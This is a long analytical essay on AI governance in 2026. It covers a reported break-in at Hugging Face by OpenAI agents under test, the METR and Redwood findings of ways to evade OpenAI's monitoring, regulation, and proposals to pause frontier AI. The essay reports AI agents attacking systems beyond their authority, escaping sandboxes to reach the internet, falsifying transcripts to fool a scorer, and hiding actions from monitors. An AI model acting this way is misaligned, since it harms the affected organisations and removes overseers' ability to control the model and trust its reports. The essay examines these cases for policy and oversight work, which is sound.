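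Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 instances in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attempted attacks. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

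### Who investigated

OpenAI and METR each published an account of the break-in on 26 August. Both found that agents given impossible tasks rarely gave up. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93% came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded some earlier cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the tests.

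The two reports differ somewhat on the agents' motive for the attack. OpenAI says the agents mainly wanted to look up solutions online. METR says they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and that the attack seemed aimed mostly at learning how the automated scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would check whether they had found the answer honestly. OpenAI also describes this belief, but as a reason the agents carried on. Hiding the answers better would help prevent such attacks if agents only wanted answers, but it would not be enough if they wanted to fool the scorer.

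METR worked under terms that no crash investigator would accept. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could study, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the terms of the investigation. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It had so many long transcripts that it relied on AI agents to analyse them, and it says those agents are often unreliable.

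METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the text. It stands by its conclusions and says the report mentions any important removals by OpenAI. Readers on the forum LessWrong were more critical in their comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One pointed out that METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and suggested that the law might have to force companies to give investigators the same access and independence as the National Transportation Safety Board.

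A more ambitious trial of outside oversight had similar limits. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed a researcher inside OpenAI to examine how it monitors its agents. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, and two settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents. They estimated that only 75–94% of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

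An outside inspector ought to find weaknesses like these. But OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes. Companies legitimately fear that evaluators will pass secrets to competitors, though nuclear and aviation inspectors also handle commercial secrets.

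### Two pauses and a shelved model

After the attack, OpenAI stopped much of the work in which its most capable models could run code or use the internet. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, for models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and had not resumed it by 26 August. OpenAI described this as temporarily slowing scaling while it tested its defences. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

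OpenAI also changed its procedures. Staff should now stop an activity if an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff had let a test continue after an alert. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. That is substantial, but far less than the cost of rebuilding a half-finished reactor.

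These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to the separate discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. The September incident was much smaller than the July one, and OpenAI caught it quickly, so the new safeguards may have limited the damage.

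On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI apparently withheld it because of these results, which is how safety frameworks are supposed to work. But OpenAI made the decision alone, and no American law would have required it.

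OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. Some escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

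OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days. The FAA kept Boeing's 737 MAX grounded in the United States for 20 months, until it was satisfied. Software is quicker to repair than an aircraft, so 11 days may have been enough, but nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide whether it was. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* said in August that a bigger test would be whether OpenAI made its emergency measures permanent requirements.

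### The law in force

Some of what OpenAI did voluntarily is becoming compulsory. The table lists the main rules, including one agreement that is not legally binding. Several apply to models whose training took more than a certain number of calculations.

| Measure | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Usually models trained with more than 10^25 calculations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
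| EU AI Act, banned uses | Sellers and users of AI systems | Avoid social scoring, harmful manipulation and some uses of facial recognition | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Since February 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
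| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a company, test its models itself, and order the company to restrict or withdraw them. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they follow the AI Act. Those that sign have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if it disrupts critical infrastructure.

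The act also bans some uses of AI outright. For example, employers generally may not use it to infer their workers' emotions. Amendments to the act added a ban on systems that make images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. But the same amendments postponed most duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 or later, according to National Law Review.

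California requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York gives companies less time to report. California's law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to tell the state how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. Bommasani and colleagues describe bills that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering in 2025, which combined published safety protocols with annual outside audits. California does not require an audit, but companies must say how far outside evaluators were involved.

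The penalties differ widely. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models would be $600 million, whereas California could demand $1 million per violation. The White House accord has no penalty. President Trump, who called it morally binding, signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI nine days after OpenAI's September incident. The accord might still help, since a company that promised to accept an auditor and then refused one would embarrass itself, but it could still carry on.

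### How the law would treat the July incident

These laws probably would not have made much difference in July. The EU could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models. Even now, its act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the July attack was never intended for the market. California's law was in force, but most of the kinds of incident it defines as critical must involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these.

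One part of the Californian definition fits better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. But they seem to have done this mainly to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI.

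A stricter deadline wouldn't have helped either, because OpenAI disclosed its role within two days of noticing the suspicious activity. The damage came because it didn't act on the warnings in May and June. Those were near misses, which aviation's confidential reporting system collects. The AI laws mostly require reports after something has gone badly wrong. A system that also collected near misses might have let other companies check their own tests before July. Anthropic's tests had gone wrong as early as April.

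### The dispute over a national law

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026. The bill covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The original version would have barred states from adding substantive duties in these areas. In November, one of the sponsors published a summary of a version that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

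Companies complain that they can't follow fifty sets of rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Conflicting rules would hurt small developers most, though the frontier laws exempt them from many duties. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that the association's chief executive says some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, replied that states can try different approaches and show Congress what works. He objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI".

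States have not been a reliable defence, however. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and, after lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one based on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements.

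The November elections may change the prospects for AI regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress and have promised to investigate AI companies, but it's unclear what laws they will propose, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Members of both parties support compulsory safety frameworks. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

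### The case for regulating step by step

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave one of the fullest defences of this approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish a model's abilities from the power that people give it. New models can appear every few months, but hospitals, banks and power companies adopt technology slowly, because they are regulated and their mistakes can be serious. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to correct many errors.

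Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without working out how to give it good intentions. Engineers already limit what a program may touch, monitor it, and build in ways to stop it, and they can do the same with AI. A company would be foolish to hand important decisions to a system that had not proved reliable in less important ones. They therefore prefer policies that make society more resilient and reduce uncertainty, such as reporting incidents and strengthening cyber defences. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a society that relies on such restrictions is badly prepared when they fail.

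The July incident supports part of their argument. Ordinary precautions, most of which already existed, would probably have prevented it. When OpenAI ran a later test with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT users get, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Many of the remedies were also familiar, such as better isolation, fewer shared passwords and clearer authority to stop a test.

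But the incident also exposes a weakness in their argument. Those agents entered Hugging Face's systems without anyone giving them the power to do so, during a test meant to establish whether such a model was dangerous. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection if a model can do serious harm while it is still inside the company developing it.

Bommasani and colleagues, writing for California's governor, take the danger of severe and possibly irreversible harm more seriously, while noting that experts disagree about how likely it is. They recommend that governments act on forecasts, simulations and tests designed to provoke failures, as well as on past harm. Under their principle of "trust but verify", companies would publish more about their safety practices and outsiders would check their claims, with legal protection for evaluators and whistleblowers. Governments would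 also revise the thresholds that decide which companies the rules cover, and replace the measure behind those thresholds if it stopped identifying the dangerous models.

Regulating AI as it is developed would address several of the problems that came to light in 2026. For example, legal protection for outside evaluators would make them less dependent on invitations from developers. Regulation would also preserve most of AI's benefits, since a medical researcher could keep using a model while the developer's security team fixed its test environments.

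### Why the aviation approach may not be enough

Rules take years to write, and frontier models change within months. The FRONTIER Act was introduced in July 2026, and its sponsors were still revising it at the end of November. OpenAI had paused and resumed training twice in that time. A rule about one kind of test may be useless once agents work in a new way. Legislators can partly avoid this by setting goals and letting an agency fill in the details, but the agency then needs people who understand the latest models, and AI companies can usually pay them more.

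Tests may also fail to show how a model will behave in use. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing this happen, but customers who give it a million tasks should expect about 100 cases. Aircraft have rare faults too, but models, unlike aircraft, increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training cut one model's rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4%. It warns that some of this reduction may reflect a better ability to spot tests, and that rare but serious failures remained.

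Companies can also loosen their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. A reasonable argument for this is that if only the careful companies stop, the careless ones take the lead. But every company can make this argument, so competition can lower everyone's standards even if they would all prefer higher ones. Laws that apply to all of them would remove much of this problem within one country. California's law requires companies to publish and follow their frameworks, but it lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and explain why.

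Even if safeguards keep improving, they may not improve fast enough. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes judging AI governance by whether audits, tests and incident reports reduce harm faster than it grows. If the rate of serious incidents per million tasks halved each year while the number of tasks quadrupled, the number of incidents would still double. Governments can't apply this test to AI because nobody publishes the incident rate. Aviation regulators can apply it to flying because they know how many flights there are and almost every crash becomes public.

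The most serious difference is that the first major AI failure could be too large to learn from. The July agents were trying to get a good score on a test, and Hugging Face could recover. A more capable model with more harmful aims, or one that helped somebody make a dangerous virus, might leave no chance to recover and learn from it. People disagree about how likely this is, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the most extreme scenarios as too speculative to guide policy. Those who take these scenarios seriously doubt that improving the rules after each incident is enough, and some would stop the development of more capable models.

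## Proposals to halt the development of more capable AI

Most people who want to stop the development of more capable AI would let everyone keep the AI they already use. They disagree about how much research to stop, how long to stop it, and what would have to happen before it could resume.

### What each proposal would give up

The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed the broadest limits, covering the development of intelligent robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines, and even the search for some kinds of knowledge. In his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he worried that all three technologies might copy themselves and turn one mistake into a disaster. He thought no defence would work, and wrote that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", as quoted by Verfassungsblog.

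In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, but no major developer paused. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further and called for a worldwide ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Researchers at their institute then drafted a treaty to enforce one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute also published a Statement on Superintelligence, which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed.

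In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would combine a ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI. That month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a milder proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for developers to improve their models more slowly without halting. His plan has the same name as *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026.

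| Proposal | What would stop | Until when | What would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Technologies too dangerous to defend against | No end date | Other research |
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Everything else |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Research on more capable AI | Somebody finds a way to survive superintelligence | Today's chatbots, self-driving cars, supervised medical AI |
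| Their institute's draft treaty, 2025 | Training runs above 10^24 calculations, and research that leads toward superintelligence | Development no longer risks catastrophe | Present uses of AI |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support | All other AI |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | Never for superintelligence; for the rest, until a new agency has rules in place | AI that the agency approves |
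| Amodei, 2026 | Nothing completely | He hopes to gain a year or two | Training, at a slower pace |

The draft treaty's limit is very strict. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times as many calculations as the treaty would allow, and California's law applies only to models that took at least a hundred times as many as the treaty would allow. Companies could go on selling the models they have, but they could not train another on the scale of GPT-4. The October statement would let them train much larger models, but nobody knows how close a company can get to superintelligence without building it by accident.

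Poor definitions let researchers get around bans on cloning, but the definition in the American bill might cover too much. The bill's summary counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a narrower test, in which a system must exceed human ability. Some models already match people at a great many tasks, so the broader definition might outlaw products that millions of people use. The new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

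A few politicians would also withdraw an existing model. Senator Chris Van Hollen said that OpenAI should remove GPT-6 Astra from public use if it could not guarantee the model's safety, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

### How slow is a slower pace?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Models could not yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from studying the models. He compares this to doing human psychology on bacteria. He says two things changed his mind in 2026. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

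Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) adds an outline for American legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a better one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

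Even with such a wait, a company could still develop four to six generations of models a year if nothing else held it back. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, make the more basic objection that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so a system that judges models one by one could give reckless companies its approval.

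*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller experiments continue. The same day, the heads of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but distrusts the company. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's response to a bill containing Amodei's own proposals will be a better test of the company than a six-week delay.

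### Why AI might need different treatment

Yudkowsky and Soares are not hostile to technology in general. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they say the FDA kills far more people by delaying drugs than it saves by keeping dangerous ones off the market. They also think the United States essentially destroyed its nuclear industry with onerous regulation, a claim that overstates what the cost studies show. If a ban on AI slowed the world down too much, they would favor building more nuclear plants and letting biochemists do more experiments.

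Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception of AI because they think people would have no chance to recover from the first serious failure. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well, rather than by writing its aims into it, so it can end up with aims that nobody intended. People notice and correct this problem in a weak system, but a superintelligence could foresee the correction, prevent it, and then use the world's resources for its own purposes. Developers can't test for this beforehand, because a test on a system too weak to escape doesn't show what a stronger one would do. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

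If advocates of a halt are right about the danger, a ban in one country would not protect people while development continued elsewhere, because a single system built anywhere could harm people everywhere. An unsafe nuclear reactor, by contrast, mostly endangers the country that built it and its neighbours.

The early steps of this argument are more convincing than the conclusion. OpenAI's agents did pursue an aim that nobody had given them, but people stopped them, and the incident doesn't show that a more capable system would be unstoppable. Amodei argues that the odds of disaster aren't fixed, because developers can change them through careful training and testing. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains why he thinks safe development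 is possible, or how he would find out in time that it wasn't.

### The benefits people would lose

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he feels the harm of delay personally. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can enjoy the benefits of superintelligence if it kills them. They would also allow medical AI as long as it had proper oversight and did not become too general. That exception may preserve few of the medical benefits if the most useful tools are the general models they want to ban.

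One way to weigh the two sides is to compare the deaths a delay would cause with the deaths it might prevent. Suppose AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of all deaths in the world. A year's delay would then lead to 10 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.125 percentage points (10 million divided by 8 billion). Even if the chance of extinction is only 1%, a year's delay would be justified if it removed more than an eighth of that risk.

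This calculation favours delay even for people much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, and even without counting future generations. But it assumes that researchers would use the year to make AI safer. If the halt only moved development to a less careful country, people would lose the benefits without being any safer. The calculation also counts a death in a hypothetical catastrophe the same as a death from a known disease, which people who distrust small made-up probabilities will object to.

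### What makes AI easier or harder to ban

Earlier bans lasted when people had little to gain by breaking them, but people would gain a lot by breaking a ban on more capable AI. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and armies and intelligence agencies want the technology too. Existing models are a partial substitute, since hospitals and businesses will need years to learn to use them, but they won't satisfy an investor or a general who expects the next model to be far better.

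Governments have given up ambitious AI research before. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, according to Verfassungsblog. That programme was easy to cancel because it had disappointed its sponsors, whereas companies are making large profits at each stage of current AI development, so the temptation to continue is much greater.

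A ban is easier to enforce because companies need tens of thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre to build a frontier model. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits on those chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips. A ban could therefore rely on a few companies refusing customers, much as a clinic can refuse a scientist who wants to edit embryos.

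This advantage may shrink over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the calculations needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today would take 10^24 in about four and a half years. In the forum debate *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, one commenter points out that regulation would be difficult if people could build a dangerous AI on an old laptop, but could be surprisingly effective if building one required hardware that only large corporations can afford. Companies also publish some models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy can modify the model, and no government can recall every copy.

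### Verifying a limit on computing power

Inspectors can't measure how intelligent a secret model is, so most of the serious proposals limit the number of calculations used to train a model. The table shows how long a training run takes if each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 does in practice.

| Size of training run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
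|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 calculations | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 calculations | 495 years | 8 years | 29 days |

The draft treaty would require owners of more than 16 such chips to keep them in monitored facilities. It could exempt smaller groups because they would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit, as the table shows.

Inspectors would first count the AI chips, using the manufacturers' records to trace each one to its buyer. They would then check that the chips were where their owners said they were. A site with 100,000 of them uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city, so it would be hard to hide from satellites and power companies.

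The hardest step is checking what the chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The owner would declare how it trained the model, and inspectors would repeat a small part of the calculation to see whether it led from one snapshot to the next. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a tenth of the chips at a site took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examined 50 at random, the chance of missing all of those involved would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

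Sampling works only on chips the inspectors know about. A hidden group of 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 calculations in about 290 days. In a country with a million chips, inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out such a run within a year. Companies sold huge numbers of chips before anyone kept track of them, and chips are small enough to smuggle. Alleged smuggling of advanced chips was under scrutiny again in November 2026.

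Inspectors might also mistake training for ordinary use, because much of the latest training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks much as it would for customers. Some limits would become obsolete as training became more efficient, so governments would have to keep lowering them. The treaty would restrict research into better training methods for this reason, but a researcher working on a small computer is much harder to find than a data centre.

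*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a split among specialists. Mauricio Baker thinks inspectors could reduce these problems to a level that nuclear arms control has handled, if they concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Others stress that chips emit no detectable radiation and that a trained model, which can spread as a computer file, has no nuclear equivalent. Both views could be right for a while, because inspectors could probably catch a company openly training a giant model but might miss a government that had spent years preparing to cheat.

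### Whether rivals would continue

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this is an objection to pausing unilaterally, and that Amodei should say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead over China is large enough to make the danger manageable.

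An agreement to halt development depends on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is. Suppose existing AI is worth 5 to each of two countries. The first to build superintelligence gets 10 and leaves the other with 0, and if both try, each has an even chance of being first. The technology might also cause a disaster, in which each country would lose 40, and this is equally likely whether one or both of them build it. The table shows each country's expected payoff.

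| Chance of disaster | Its own choice | If the rival halts | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Halt | 5 | −2 |
| 5% | Build | 7.5 | 2.75 |
| 20% | Halt | 5 | −8 |
| 20% | Build | 0 | −4 |

If more capable AI has a 5% chance of causing disaster, each country does better by building it regardless of what its rival does, even though both would be better off if both halted. An agreement to halt would then need penalties for cheating. The incentives change when the chance reaches 10%. At 20%, each country would rather halt as long as it is confident that the other will, so inspections alone could sustain an agreement by giving each country that confidence. Persuading governments that the danger is real may therefore do as much for an agreement as better inspections.

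Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by the political scientist Hatz, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each could destroy the other. The group doubts that governments will agree on AI until they share an understanding of what makes it stable. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on threats instead, so that any power that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would expect rivals to sabotage its data centres. This requires less trust than a treaty, but a government that misjudged what was happening inside a data centre could start a war.

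### Washington and Beijing at the end of 2026

President Trump has ruled out a general slowdown in AI development. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the United Nations in September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was talking about "superintelligence", but he had decided that American documents should use "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, so he wasn't necessarily promising to build the hypothetical system that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

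The bill from Sanders and Casar was unlikely to pass the Congress sitting in September 2026. Democrats have since won both houses, but few have endorsed a permanent ban, and Trump could veto one. The pause on recursive self-improvement that Representative Ro Khanna wants might attract more support because it would restrict only one of the industry's activities.

China hasn't offered to slow down either. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given the newspaper some grounds for this, since he wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to deny it advanced chips.

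At a summit in Washington in late September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the next meeting by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese text, which calls it the AI Dialogue.

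An incident channel between the United States and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid on their own, the US government could use the channel to say that it had not ordered an attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* says somebody still has to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

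Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has agreed to limit the training of more capable models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

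### Concentrated power, permanent bans and sudden jumps

Critics worry that a worldwide ban would require a worldwide police state. Whoever controls the chips would decide who may use them, and the companies or governments that already have the best models would keep their advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that ordinary people don't keep dozens of advanced chips in their garages, so most would hardly notice a ban. This is a good answer as long as dangerous training requires a data centre. If a few ordinary computers were ever enough, inspectors would have to watch far more people, and the critics would have a much stronger case. Unrestricted development could also concentrate power in the first company or government to succeed.

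A temporary halt might also never end. Nuclear power shows how this can happen unplanned, as builders lose their skills, investors leave and officials find it safer to refuse approval. The conditions in the October statement would be hard to meet, since scientists still disagree about the effects of low doses of radiation after decades of research. A pause could instead expire on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it, so its supporters would have to justify extending it. But the date might arrive before anyone had made the technology safe. People who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone have no reason to object to a permanent ban, but others do, because they hope advanced AI will eventually help humanity survive other dangers.

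A halt could make later progress more abrupt. Suppose companies stopped training for three years, while each year the supply of chips doubled and better methods halved the calculations required. When the halt ended, they could train with 64 times as much effective computing power as before. Without the halt, they would have reached that level in smaller steps and could have learned from the failures at each step.

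Governments could reduce the danger of a sudden jump in AI capabilities when a halt ends by also limiting chip production, or by raising the limit on training gradually. If they let companies train with four times as much effective computing power every six months, the jump would be spread over a year and a half. Companies would also buy fewer chips during the halt if they couldn't use them to train better models. But a government that lifts a ban because it fears a rival is unlikely to raise the limit gradually, so the danger is greatest if the halt collapses.

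### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology for AI. The works agree that both technologies can do great good and great harm, and that governments see both as strategically important. They also list large differences: AI has many more uses, private companies lead its development, software is hard to monitor, and no event has created the kind of agreement about its dangers that followed Hiroshima.

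She argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences because it gives people terms for describing deterrence and arms races, provides examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is persuasive, but her review can't show that nuclear technology is a better guide than aviation or biology, because she selected works that already drew lessons from nuclear technology.

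Computer chips may be more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the enriched uranium to which they are often compared in proposals to halt AI development. The same chips can train many models, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. A finished model can also be copied at almost no cost, so controlling chips can delay a new model but can't contain one that has escaped. A ban on training would have to work before anyone built the dangerous system, whereas nuclear agreements have coexisted with thousands of finished bombs.

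The nuclear record also gives little reason to hope that an accident will bring about a halt. Some participants in the forum debate on curtailing AI research expect a disaster to slow AI development as Three Mile Island slowed the construction of American reactors. Others reply that experts might disagree for a year about whether AI had caused the disaster, that projects could move abroad, and that regulators largely left military nuclear work alone. One predicted that a large disaster would bring strong rules but a small one would not. The break-in at Hugging Face has so far fit the second half of that prediction, since it alarmed legislators and companies but did not change Trump's policy.

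The most useful precedent is probably the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body should control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. Governments took such ideas seriously for a few years after the war, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues think it did so because the plan looked like a way to preserve the American lead. An American proposal to limit AI training while keeping the best chips from China would invite the same suspicion. To get China to agree, the United States would probably have to accept inspections of its own data centres and offer something in return, such as a share of the benefits or fewer restrictions on chips for permitted uses.
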